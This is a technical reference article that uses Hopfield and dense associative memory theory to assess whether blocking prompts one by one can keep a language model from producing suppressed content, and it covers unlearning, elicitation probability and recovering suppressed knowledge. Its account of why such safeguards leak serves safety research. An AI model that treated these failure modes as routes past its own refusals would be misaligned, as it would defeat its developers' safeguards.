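# How Many Inputs Lead to a Suppressed Behavior: Associative Memory Theory and Language Models

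## Associative memory and the argument against patching prompts

An associative memory returns a stored item when it receives a cue that resembles the item or is linked to it. Ordinary computer memory uses addresses, so a program reads an item by specifying its location, such as 4,096. An associative memory can use part of the item's content instead of an address. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of a memory that holds the full reference to a 1941 physics article by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the whole entry, including the journal and page number. An ideal memory could retrieve it even from the misspelling "Vannier, (1941)".

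Many other fragments would presumably retrieve the reference too, which makes it easier to recall but harder to hide. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often want to hide material a model may have learned, such as somebody's home address, a copyrighted passage or dangerous instructions. One approach is to find the prompts that bring the material out and block them one at a time. Whether this can work depends on how many such prompts exist and on what "how many" means.

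### Cues, attractors and basins

The vocabulary comes from small networks in which every term has an exact meaning. A Hopfield network has N units, each of which takes the value +1 or −1. A state is one setting of all the units, so there are 2ᴺ possible states. Numbers known as weights link the units in pairs. One unit at a time adds up the weighted values of the others and takes the sign of the total, and this goes on until no unit changes any more. (Each change lowers a quantity that physicists call the energy, which is why the process has to stop.)

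A stored pattern is an item that the weights allow the system to reproduce, in this case a particular state. A cue is an input from which retrieval starts: a starting state here, a prompt in a language model. Overlap measures how well a state agrees with a stored pattern. If ξᵢ is the value of unit i in the pattern and sᵢ its value in the current state, the overlap is

m = (1/N) Σ ξᵢsᵢ

The overlap between two patterns is 1 when they are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Flipping a fraction f of the units in one of two identical patterns lowers the overlap from 1 to 1 − 2f. Dehghani (2026) simulated a network of 400 units with 18 random stored patterns in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. Given a cue with 28 percent of one pattern's units flipped, which has an overlap of 0.44 with that pattern, the network recovered the pattern exactly.

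An attractor is a state to which nearby states return under the system's own updates, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end there. Basins have irregular edges. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from damaged copies. When the cue differed from the nearest memory in five units or fewer, the network reached that memory more than 90 percent of the time. When it differed in 12 units, the network did so only about 20 percent of the time. The irregularity arises partly because the units update in random order.

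It is less clear that a prompt to a language model has a basin. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* that the usual language model runs through a fixed number of steps and then produces an output, whether or not its state has settled. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) argues for a broader definition, under which any system that forms basins of attraction around data is an associative memory, with or without an energy function. But Pham's language experiments used diffusion models, which repair a corrupted passage over many rounds. A typical chatbot writes one word at a time and doesn't revise earlier words, so the result may not apply to it. A safer, more neutral term is an item's cue set, which is the set of all inputs that lead to the item, whether or not they form one connected region or a true basin.

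### Three ways to measure a cue set

Dehghani notes that the size of a basin depends, among other things, on how one draws the cues. The same holds for cue sets in general, and three measures are worth keeping apart:

- the number of cues, a plain count;
- their share of all possible inputs, which equals the chance that an input drawn uniformly at random is a cue;
- their probability in use, which is the chance that an input drawn from those people actually send is a cue.

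A cue set can contain a huge number of inputs and still be a tiny share of all possible inputs. Suppose a system accepts strings of 100 binary digits and releases a secret whenever the first 50 digits match a fixed password. The other 50 digits can be anything, so the cue set has 2⁵⁰ members, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Blocking a million of them every second would take about 36 years. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so only about one in 1.1 quadrillion is a cue. If people sent a billion random strings a day, the first cue would take about 3,000 years to appear on average.

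Neither figure determines the third measure, the probability in use. It is close to zero if nobody knows the password and close to one if the password appears on the login page.

In a small Hopfield network, by contrast, the share of starting states that lead to a given memory can be large. Hopfield also started the 30-unit network from random states, which amounts to estimating these shares by sampling. About 85 percent of the runs ended in one of the five patterns or their mirror images, which such a network also stores. That averages 8.5 percent for each of the ten memories, though the most common came up about 20 times as often as the least common.

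For language models, the share is usually the least informative of the three. Almost all possible strings are gibberish that nobody will ever send, so the share may be tiny only because there is so much gibberish.

With language models, it is also less clear which prompts belong to the cue set, because the models choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a refusal nine times and the forbidden answer the tenth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assign each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior. Many of the prompts they examined had small but nonzero probabilities, for instance below 0.01. Defining a cue set therefore requires choosing a cutoff and counting the prompts above it. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.01 falls outside the set if the cutoff is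 one half, but a user who sends it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

### What a transformer does with a prompt

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position in the text and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

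h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream that enters the layer and h″ is what leaves it.

The first addition is attention, which moves information between positions. Every position computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more weight the first position gives to the second. The weights add up to one, and the position receives the correspondingly weighted average of the values. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", attention can carry information about the tower to the last word, where the model needs it. (The arithmetic is close to that of one family of associative memories.)

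The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants and σ is a simple nonlinear function. W₁ usually expands the vector into a much longer one, and W₂ returns it to its original length. Barez and colleagues associate attention with routing information, and MLP layers with transforming it and retrieving facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

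A prompt changes the numbers computed inside the model but not its weights. Training sets the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far fewer examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests, among other things.

Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This matters for hiding information because a transformer can in principle compute an answer in its middle layers and delete it before it reaches the output.

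### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes an item less likely to appear but leaves the information that produces it in the weights, while removal changes the weights so that no cue can retrieve the item. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods of "unlearning", or attempts to make a model forget, by whether their designers intend suppression or removal. Fine-tuning a model to answer "I don't know" is suppression by design. Ideally, unlearning would produce the same result as retraining the model from the start without the unwanted data. However, *SoK* discusses evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge behave like suppression.

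It is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether an item has been removed or only suppressed. An item has been removed only if no cue can retrieve it, including cues nobody has tried. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, warns that a model may still contain an item it fails to produce under test.

Researchers have therefore started to examine models' internal features. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to transformer-based image classifiers to make them forget one class of picture, such as birds. They then pushed the internal features for "bird" in a middle layer back towards their original values, and well past them, and checked whether the classifier recognized birds again. With two of the methods, accuracy on birds went from 0 to 100 percent at each of the three layers they tried. Even a model retrained only on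 the other classes, starting from a general-purpose pretrained network, recovered to over 95 percent. With one method, EU-K, which resets layers, accuracy stayed at zero throughout.

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress information. That is probably right, but the test slightly favors this conclusion. The restored features come from the original model, so a recovery is better evidence that the later layers can still use the information than that the earlier layers still produce it. A user who only supplies inputs also cannot adjust a middle layer.

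*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for removal than the one used here. It requires that nobody be able to recover the content from the model's outputs or hidden representations. Content that left a trace no prompt could reach would fail that standard but still count as removed here, because the question is whether any cue can retrieve it.

Even the weaker standard is hard to meet. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model which no longer recalls a fact directly can often reconstruct it from related knowledge. For example, if a model has lost the country of somebody's birth but still has the city, a user can recover the country with a question or two. Removal has to prevent this kind of reconstruction as well.

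### The argument in four premises

A prompt patch is a change meant to stop one particular input, or a finite list of inputs, from producing a behavior. It might be a filter that recognizes the prompt or a small adjustment to the model. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs of the second kind, shows what the starting point looks like. Each item is a single prompt together with an answer in which a specific model really did give harmful help, and the task is to repair that failure. The case against relying on such repairs runs as follows:

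1. The weights still hold the item.
2. Too many cues lead to it for anyone to list them.
3. Each prompt patch covers only a small part of those cues.
4. Someone will eventually use a cue that no patch covers.

Therefore, blocking prompts one at a time will not keep the behavior from appearing.

Premise one is false if the developer has removed the item from the model or if the model never learned it. The layer-resetting method in the experiment by Jang and colleagues suggests that removal is possible, at least for a class of pictures in an image classifier.

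Premise two would fail if the cue set were small, for example if a behavior appeared only after one exact phrase. The premise can still hold when cues make up a small share of all possible inputs. In the earlier password example, one in every quadrillion strings opens the system, yet there are still far too many of these strings to list.

The password example does threaten premise three. A single rule that rejects every string with the right first 50 digits blocks all 1.1 quadrillion cues at once. A set of cues can be too long to list but easy to describe, and a patch that captures the description covers the whole set. Something similar but less exact happens in language models, because fine-tuning on some prompts can change the response to others. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a direct attempt to use this effect.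 The model is trained on 100 harmful requests, each paired with disguised versions, to refuse the disguised versions as it refuses the plain one. It is then tested on 100 different requests. If refusal carries over to nearly all disguises absent from training, premise three is false for that kind of repair. Premise three would also be false, but trivially, if the model refused everything, so any test of coverage also has to check the response to harmless prompts.

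Premise four is about probability in use. If n prompts arrive and prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and they estimate that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day. A behavior that occurs once in a million answers would occur about a thousand times in every billion. The premise is false if the remaining cues are so improbable, or the traffic so light, that nobody enters one while the system is in service. It can also be false for one group of users and true for another. The formula has to be applied to the prompts people send after the patch, because a person who wants the item and finds one wording blocked will try another.

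## A classical Hopfield network: counting the cues and blocking them one by one

In a Hopfield network, two of the four premises can be checked by counting the cues around a memory and calculating how many of them a patch covers. The number of cues is enormous, as the argument requires, but the effect of a patch depends heavily on whether it filters inputs or changes the weights.

### Storing patterns and lowering the energy

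Suppose a network of N units has to store p patterns, and write ξᵢ(k) for the value of unit i in pattern k. The Hebbian rule, which takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, sets the weight between units i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) [ξᵢ(1)ξⱼ(1) + ξᵢ(2)ξⱼ(2) + … + ξᵢ(p)ξⱼ(p)]

and gives no unit a connection to itself, so Jᵢᵢ = 0. Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight if the two units agree in that pattern and subtracts 1/N if they disagree. As Dehghani points out, no single weight contains a readable copy of a memory, because every weight mixes contributions from all of them.

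In symbols, the total that unit i receives from the others during retrieval is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ

Physicists call this sum the local field, and the unit takes its sign. (If the field is exactly zero, the unit keeps its value.) The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ. To see why the energy never rises, consider a single unit. The weights are symmetric, meaning that Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, so all the terms that involve unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. If the unit flips, this becomes +sᵢhᵢ, and the energy changes by 2sᵢhᵢ. But a unit flips only when its field has the opposite sign from its current value, and in that case sᵢhᵢ is negative. So every flip lowers the energy. There are finitely many states, and the network has to stop somewhere.

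The proof assumes that the weights are symmetric and that the units update one at a time. If all the units update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever. The proof also doesn't establish whether the network stops at the memory that the cue resembles, a different memory, or a state that nobody stored.

With Hebbian weights the energy has a second form, apart from a constant:

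E = −(N/2)(m₁² + m₂² + … + mₚ²)

Here mₖ is the overlap between the current state and pattern k. A state has low energy if it agrees strongly with some pattern. The network also stores each pattern's mirror image because the overlaps are squared, so an overlap of −1 lowers the energy as much as an overlap of 1.

### Signal and crosstalk

Whether a cue works depends on a competition inside the local field. Suppose the cue is a damaged copy of pattern 1. Inserting the Hebbian weights into the field gives, to a good approximation,

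hᵢ = m₁ξᵢ(1) + [m₂ξᵢ(2) + … + mₚξᵢ(p)]

The first term is the signal, which pushes unit i towards its value in pattern 1 with a strength equal to the overlap. The bracketed terms are crosstalk. For random patterns, each of the other overlaps is a random number of typical size 1/√N, so the crosstalk behaves like noise with a standard deviation of about √(p/N).

Dehghani's published run had 400 units and 18 patterns, so 17 patterns contribute crosstalk, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the network starts exactly on pattern 1, the signal is 1, or nearly five standard deviations, and the chance that crosstalk outweighs it at a given unit is below one in a million. If the network starts from the cue with 28 percent of its units flipped, the signal is only 0.44, or 2.1 standard deviations. Even so, crosstalk would initially outweigh the signal at only about 1.6 percent of the units,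 compared with the 28 percent that are wrong in the cue. Each corrected unit raises the overlap, which strengthens the signal for the next one, so the run ended on the exact pattern.

### What the 0.138N capacity means

Each additional pattern adds crosstalk, and with enough patterns retrieval fails. Hopfield estimated from simulations that a network can hold about 0.15N patterns before errors become severe. In a network of 100 units, 5 stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half ended in a stable state with fewer than five errors, while the rest ended in quite different states. With 500 patterns, none was stable.

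The more precise figure of 0.138N came later, from Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky in the 1980s. It does not follow from the simple noise estimate above. At a load of 0.138 that estimate predicts errors in only about 0.4 percent of the units, which seems harmless. But wrong units change the overlaps with the other patterns, this adds crosstalk, and the extra crosstalk produces more wrong units. Their theory takes this feedback into account. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, obtained the same number in a closed form, which one can rearrange as

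α = max over x of ½ [erf(x)/x − (2/√π)e^(−x²)]²

where α is the load p/N and erf is the error function from statistics. The variable x measures the strength of the signal relative to the crosstalk, after feedback, and erf(x) is the overlap between the final state and the stored pattern. The largest possible value is 0.1379, at x ≈ 1.51. There the overlap is about 0.967, so roughly 1.6 percent of the units are wrong. At higher loads the equation has no solution and the network has no state near the pattern to settle in.

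The 0.138 figure therefore depends on several assumptions. The patterns are random and independent, with +1 and −1 equally likely. The weights follow the Hebbian rule, the updates are random only in their order, the network is extremely large, and recall counts as successful even if a few units are wrong. If recall has to be perfect, the capacity no longer grows in proportion to N. McEliece, Posner and colleagues (1987) found in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* that all the patterns are then stable up to about N/(4 ln N), and most of them up to N/(2 ln N). Stojnic also found a capacity of about 0.130N under a stricter definition of a basin, which requires an energy barrier around the pattern that is higher than the pattern's own energy.

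For 400 units, the usual limit of 0.138N is about 55 patterns, and the two limits for perfect recall are about 17 and 33. Dehghani's 18 patterns are well below the usual limit but just above the strictest one. The higher-order memories in the next section change how the units interact, which lets them store far more patterns.

Past the limit, the standard network loses all its memories, old and new. Physicists call this catastrophic forgetting.

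### States that nobody stored

Even below capacity, the network has stable states that match no single stored pattern. The simplest is a majority vote among three patterns, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. The majority agrees with any given one of the three in six of the eight possible sign combinations, so this mixture matches each pattern in three quarters of the units, for an overlap of ½. Its local field is half the sum of the three patterns plus crosstalk. Half the sum has the same sign as the majority, so the mixture is stable if the crosstalk is weak enough. Its energy is about −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a pure memory, which makes it a shallower minimum.

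*‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983) describes a related kind of false memory, using names and colors. If grey resembles black and white equally, a network that has stored "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may produce "Walter, grey", a combination it never stored. *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model* (Komlos and Paturi, 1988) proves that the number of such false memories grows exponentially with the size of the network, and that they attract nearby states much as real memories do.

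### Counting the cues around one memory

How many cues resemble the successful one? In a network of 400 units, 28 percent is 112 units. The number of states that differ from the pattern in at most 112 places is

C(400, 0) + C(400, 1) + … + C(400, 112)

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose which k units to flip. The binary entropy function gives a quick estimate of such sums. If f is the fraction of flipped units, the number of states is about 2 to the power N·H(f), where

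H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

For f = 0.28, H is 0.855, and the estimate is about 10¹⁰³. This estimate is always slightly too high, and adding up the terms themselves gives 7.3 × 10¹⁰¹, or roughly 10¹⁰². (This count and the covering figures below are this reference's own calculations.) The network has 2⁴⁰⁰ states, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, so the states within 112 flips make up around 3 in 10¹⁹ of the total. As in the password example from the first section, they are a tiny share of the total but still far too many to list.

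These states are near the memory, but one successful run doesn't prove that they all lead to it, and not all of them can. Two random patterns differ in about 200 of the 400 units, so a state halfway between them is about 100 flips from each. That state is within 112 flips of both memories but can't reliably lead to both. Mixtures are another obstacle, because a mixture of three patterns is also only about 100 flips from each of them.

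Such exceptions are very hard to find by chance. A cue with 112 randomly chosen flips has almost no overlap with the other 17 patterns, and the signal estimate suggests that most such cues succeed. Komlos and Paturi stress this difference between random and worst-case damage. Simulations show only what happens with random damage, because no one can try every possible set of flips. Komlos and Paturi proved a much weaker result for worst-case damage. With fewer than N/(4 ln N) patterns, every cue within 2.4 percent of a memory recovers it.

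For 400 units, 2.4 percent is nine flips. The theorem applies to very large networks and to slightly fewer than 18 patterns, so it doesn't strictly cover this run. But about 7 × 10¹⁷ states lie within nine flips of a memory, so even on the most cautious reading, the cue set of a single memory is too large to list.

*The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory is Exponential* (Chou, 1987) uses the same entropy formula to limit how many memories any associative memory can store. If every memory needs its own ball of cues, the number of memories can grow no faster than 2 to the power N(1 − H(f)). For 400 units and 28 percent damage, this limit is on the order of 10¹⁷, while the Hopfield network can store only about 55.

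### Random starts, and what unlearning does to them

Hopfield and colleagues often reached stored memories by accident, although the share of 3 in 10¹⁹ makes that look almost impossible. They stored five memories in 32 units, started the network from random states, and measured each memory's accessibility, the fraction of random starts that end in it. About three times as many starts ended in the most accessible memory as in the least accessible. (They show the individual fractions only as curves on a graph whose scale ends at 0.4.) In Hopfield's earlier 30-unit network, the average share per memory was 8.5 percent.

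The gap is mainly due to network size. In a network of 32 units, the states within nine flips of a memory, again 28 percent of the units, make up 1 percent of all states, and that share falls exponentially as networks grow. The other reason is that a basin can extend well past 28 percent. The average share in these small networks was 8.5 percent, so most of the cues must have been more than nine flips away. We can't assume the same shares for 400 units, because a random state there typically has an overlap of only 0.05 with any given pattern, compared with 0.18 for 32 units, and there are more patterns and false memories it could settle into. The states within 112 flips are the cues that clearly resemble the memory, but the full basin may be larger by many orders of magnitude.

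Hopfield and colleagues measured these shares because they wanted to even them out. They called the unevenness the "50% of all stimuli remind me of sex" problem. Their remedy was to start from a random state, let the network settle in some final state f, and then change each weight slightly in the opposite direction from learning:

ΔJᵢⱼ = −εfᵢfⱼ

with ε = 0.01 in units where storing a memory adds a full fᵢfⱼ. The procedure raises the energy of f and shrinks its whole valley. Memories with wide valleys come up more often and so lose more. With repetition, the ratio between the most and least accessible memory fell from 3 to 1.4, and fewer starts ended in false memories. Too much unlearning eventually destroyed the real memories too.

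Later researchers call this procedure dreaming, after a hypothesis by Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison that the brain erases unwanted associations during sleep. Dreaming also lets a network store more memories. Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, used networks of a few hundred units and counted a memory as retrievable if at most 2 percent of its units were wrong. With the right amount of dreaming, the critical load rose from 0.138 to about 0.8. Earlier work had put the critical load with dreaming at about 0.59 for perfect recall. When dreaming continued past the best amount, the number of retrievable memories fell to zero.

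Several methods avoid that collapse. *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues, 2024) pairs every unlearning step with a step that reinforces a randomly chosen stored pattern. The resulting networks can train indefinitely and hold up to N random patterns. Marinari and colleagues note that the learning and unlearning steps have to balance almost exactly, and they cap the size of each weight instead. The cap reduces capacity, but it removes the sudden collapse, and the oldest patterns fade as new ones arrive. Dreaming roughly triples the number of patterns such a network can hold, from about 0.04N to 0.14N. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) studies a version without dreaming. It subtracts the average correlations that units show when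 the network is very noisy, and the paper's theory and simulations suggest that this suppresses false memories.

The word "unlearning" is misleading here for readers who know it from language models. Dreaming starts from random states, so it cannot target a particular memory. It mostly makes the wanted memories easier to reach, and in moderate amounts it gives them more cues, whereas someone trying to hide a memory would want it to have fewer.

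### Blocking regions of cues

Suppose a developer wants to keep the 400-unit network from returning pattern 1 and knows only some of the cues that retrieve it. The most direct patch is a filter in front of the network that rejects a known cue and every state that differs from it in at most 10 percent of the units. This is generous, since a single patch covers all states within 40 flips of the cue, about 2.2 × 10⁵⁵ states.

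Dividing the number of states near the memory by the number each patch covers gives a lower limit on the number of patches:

7.3 × 10¹⁰¹ / 2.2 × 10⁵⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁴⁶

The true number would be higher because the patches overlap and many of them stick out beyond the region. Wider patches help a great deal, though not enough until they become almost as wide as the region itself:

| Flips that each patch tolerates | States covered per patch | Fewest patches needed |
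|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.3 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| 40 (10%) | 2.2 × 10⁵⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 80 (20%) | 5.6 × 10⁸⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 (25%) | 3.3 × 10⁹⁶ | 220,000 |

The calculation overstates the task because it treats every state within 112 flips as a cue that needs blocking. But even if only one in a million of those states led to the memory, the developer would still need at least 3 × 10⁴⁰ of the 10 percent patches.

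The patches do so badly because of high-dimensional geometry. Two cues that each have 28 percent of the memory's units flipped at random differ from each other in about 40 percent of their units, so each is closer to the memory than to the other cue. A filter built around one known cue will therefore nearly always miss the next one. Centering the patch on the memory itself doesn't help much either, because almost all the states in the region lie near its outer edge. Only about one in 220,000 is within 100 flips of the memory.

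The developer might try to build the patches into the network by storing a harmless decoy at each known cue, so that nearby states end there instead. But the network can hold only about 55 patterns and already stores 18, so after about 37 decoys it would approach the load at which recall fails for every stored pattern. Each decoy must also differ enough from the other stored patterns. When Hopfield stored two similar patterns in a network of 100 units, both were usually stable if they differed in 30 units, but they often fused if they differed in only 10.

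All of this applies to patches that block cues for resembling earlier ones. A single rule that rejects any state within 112 flips of pattern 1 would cover the entire region, but the developer would need to know the pattern to write it.

### Subtracting a memory from the weights

A developer who knows the pattern has a better option anyway. The Hebbian weights are a sum with one term for each pattern, so it is enough to subtract the unwanted term:

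Jᵢⱼ → Jᵢⱼ − (1/N) ξᵢ(1)ξⱼ(1)

This changes all 79,800 weights in a single step and leaves exactly the network that would have existed if pattern 1 had never been stored. The signal for pattern 1 disappears from every local field, whatever the cue. Only crosstalk from the other 17 patterns remains, and it agrees with pattern 1 no more often than chance. Pattern 1 has therefore been removed in the strict sense, regardless of how many cues led to it.

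Finding the pattern is easy too. A developer who has found one successful cue can run the network from it, read off the final state and subtract that. Any successful cue works, because the network turns them all into the same pattern. This is also why there are too many cues to block.

The developer could also subtract the cue instead of the final state, which is the closest thing in a Hopfield network to training a model against one prompt. The effect can be roughly estimated from signal and crosstalk. (These estimates are this reference's own and describe average behavior, not a simulated run.) Suppose the developer subtracts the term for a cue with 28 percent of its units flipped. A network started on that cue is now pushed away from it, so the cue fails to recall the memory. But if the network starts on pattern 1, the signal is still 0.56 for the 72 percent of units where the cue was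 right, and 1.44 for the others. With crosstalk of 0.21, the memory stays almost completely stable. A second cue with its own random damage also still works. After the first update, about 8 percent of its units would be wrong, down from 28, and it would improve from there.

So the first patch fixes only the case it was made for, as the argument against patching predicts, but the effect of further patches accumulates. Each subtracted cue has an overlap of 0.44 with the memory and lowers its signal by 0.44², or 0.19, on average. The damage falls in different places each time and averages out, while the part that all the cues share adds up. After five patches to the weights, the average signal has fallen from 1 to about 0.03, so untried cues no longer work either and the memory is effectively gone, which 10⁴⁶ filters could not achieve.

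This result considerably weakens the third premise, at least for this kind of network. It depends on the memory having a single term in the weights and on each cue being damaged independently. If all the patched cues had the same 112 units flipped, the subtractions would keep removing the same wrong version of the memory, and a cue with different damage could still retrieve the memory.

Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, examines a case where it has none. Each original pattern, or archetype, stays outside the network. The network stores only M noisy copies of it, each with an overlap of r with the original. If the load is low enough, the network can still recover the archetype, because the copies jointly produce a signal for it of strength r²M. Ten copies with a tenth of their units flipped have r = 0.8 and give a signal of 6.4. Subtracting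 one of the copies lowers it only to 5.76. Subtracting the archetype's own term once, as one would for an ordinary pattern, lowers it to 5.4. A developer could delete a stored item completely, with the right formula, and the network would go on producing what the item had in common with the others. (The same arithmetic counts against the decoys, since each decoy stored near a memory adds to the memory's signal.)

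Dreaming may make such archetypes even harder to remove. *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (2026) describes how dreaming, if it stops at the right moment, eliminates mixtures of copies from different archetypes but preserves mixtures of copies from the same archetype. The basins of the preserved mixtures merge into a broad basin around the archetype. Serricchio and colleagues trained their daydreaming networks on images of handwritten digits and found attractors close to digits that were not in the training data. A fact that appears in thousands of documents, worded slightly differently each time, is presumably more like an archetype than a pattern stored once.

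## A dense associative memory and its relation to attention

The Hopfield network holds few patterns because each one disturbs the retrieval of all the others. A dense associative memory weakens this crosstalk by exaggerating differences in overlap. Apart from a constant factor, its energy is

E = −(m₁ⁿ + m₂ⁿ + … + mₚⁿ)

where mₖ is again the overlap between the current state and pattern k, and n is a whole number. Setting n = 2 gives the classical network. The local field on unit i, again up to a constant, is approximately

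hᵢ = ξᵢ(1)m₁ⁿ⁻¹ + ξᵢ(2)m₂ⁿ⁻¹ + … + ξᵢ(p)mₚⁿ⁻¹

so each pattern pushes the unit towards its own value with a strength that depends on the overlap raised to the power n − 1.

The cue in the previous section had an overlap of 0.44 with its memory in a network of 400 units. An unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of about 0.05 with that cue, so in the classical network the correct pattern has about 9 times as much influence as a typical unrelated one. The ratio is 77 with n = 3 and about 680 with n = 4.

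The competitors still add up, and their total behaves like noise with a standard deviation of √((2n − 3)!! p/Nⁿ⁻¹). The double factorial (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3, which is 1, 3 and 15 for n = 2, 3 and 4. Krotov and colleagues calculate how many patterns fit if a unit that starts at its correct value should have less than a 1 percent chance of flipping:

p = Nⁿ⁻¹ / (6.6 × (2n − 3)!!)

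For 400 units, this gives about 60 patterns with n = 2 (close to the classical limit), about 8,000 with n = 3, and about 640,000 with n = 4. If an exponential function replaces the power, the capacity grows like 2 to the power N/2, which is about 10⁶⁰ patterns for 400 units.

### A threshold for recall

A larger capacity doesn't by itself tell us how damaged a cue can be. Mimura, Sumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory*, derive an approximate rule for how the overlap changes from one update to the next:

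m → erf( mⁿ⁻¹ / √(2(2n − 3)!! α) )

Here α is the load, defined for these networks as p/Nⁿ⁻¹. The fraction is the ratio of the signal to the crosstalk, and the error function converts it into the overlap after the update.

With n = 3 and a load of 0.01, the rule becomes m → erf(m²/0.245). An initial overlap of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.98 and then 1.00, so the network recovers the memory in three steps. An initial overlap of 0.20 falls to 0.18, 0.15, 0.11, 0.05 and then 0.01, so the network loses nearly all resemblance to the memory. The network recovers the memory only if the initial overlap is above about 0.22, which means fewer than about 39 percent of the cue's units are flipped.

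The rule is this simple partly because, as Mimura and colleagues found, the strength of the crosstalk does not depend on the overlap with the memory being recalled when n is 3 or more. In the classical network it does, and a recall that starts well can fail later. But the rule assumes an infinitely large network, random patterns and simultaneous updates of all units, and it ignores how a unit's past values feed back into its own field.

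In *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, Gaikwad (2026) simulated networks of 200, 400 and 600 units with n = 3, updating one unit at a time. A run succeeded if at least 95 percent of the units ended up correct. The table compares the rule's threshold with the damage at which about half the simulated runs succeeded.

| Load p/N² | Patterns in 400 units | Lowest overlap that works, by the rule | Units flipped, by the rule | Units flipped, in simulation |
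|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 800 | 0.15 | 42% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 0.22 | 39% | 38% |
| 0.02 | 3,200 | 0.32 | 34% | 35% |

The agreement is better than one might expect for such small networks, but the simulated figures average over the three sizes, and the success rate depends on size. At a load of 0.005 and 38 percent damage, it was 53 percent with 200 units, 88 percent with 400 and 100 percent with 600.

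Basins keep shrinking as the load rises. At a load of 0.05, the rule's threshold is an overlap of 0.53. In Gaikwad's runs with 500 units at that load, starts at an overlap of 0.50 still succeeded 74 percent of the time with one-at-a-time updates, but only 32 percent with simultaneous updates. The rule's limit is a load of 0.084, where a cue needs an overlap of about 0.84, which allows only 8 percent damage.

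So a dense memory with 1,600 patterns tolerates 39 percent damage, more than the 28 percent in the classical example with 18 patterns. In 400 units, 39 percent is 156 flips, and about 1.7 × 10¹¹⁵ states lie within that distance of a memory. That is about 20 trillion times the number within 112 flips, and covering them would take almost 10⁶⁰ of the 10 percent filters from the previous section.

There can also be a second region of cues, among states that mostly disagree with the memory. With n = 3 the rule squares the overlap, so it gives the same result for −0.40 as for 0.40. If all units update at once, a state that disagrees with the memory in 70 percent of its units jumps to a positive overlap in a single step. If the units update one at a time, the overlap has to pass through zero, where the signal vanishes. Gaikwad's sequential runs never succeeded from starts with 60 or 75 percent of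 the units flipped. The cue set thus depends on how the system updates as well as on what it stores, and a filter built around cues that resemble the memory would miss the second region.

### Damage chosen by an adversary

The damage so far was random. Gaikwad also gives a bound for an adversary who flips ρN correct units before every full round of updates. According to the theorem, the network still recovers the memory if

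ρ < ½ (1/n − 2(n − 1)p/Nⁿ⁻¹)

The theorem requires the stored patterns to be well separated, meaning that whenever the overlap with the target is at least some value γ, the overlap with every other pattern stays below a smaller limit. The proof also requires the total crosstalk at each unit to be weaker than the signal.

The stated bound looks too generous. For n = 3 and a load of 0.02 it allows 12.7 percent, but in simulations with 500 units and a starting overlap of 0.6, the success rate fell to about half at 10 percent. The proof in the appendix supports only a bound 1 − γ times as large, which is about 5 percent for γ = 0.6 and is consistent with the simulations. An adversary who picked the most vulnerable units did no more harm than one who picked among them at random, but neither tried to steer the state towards another memory.

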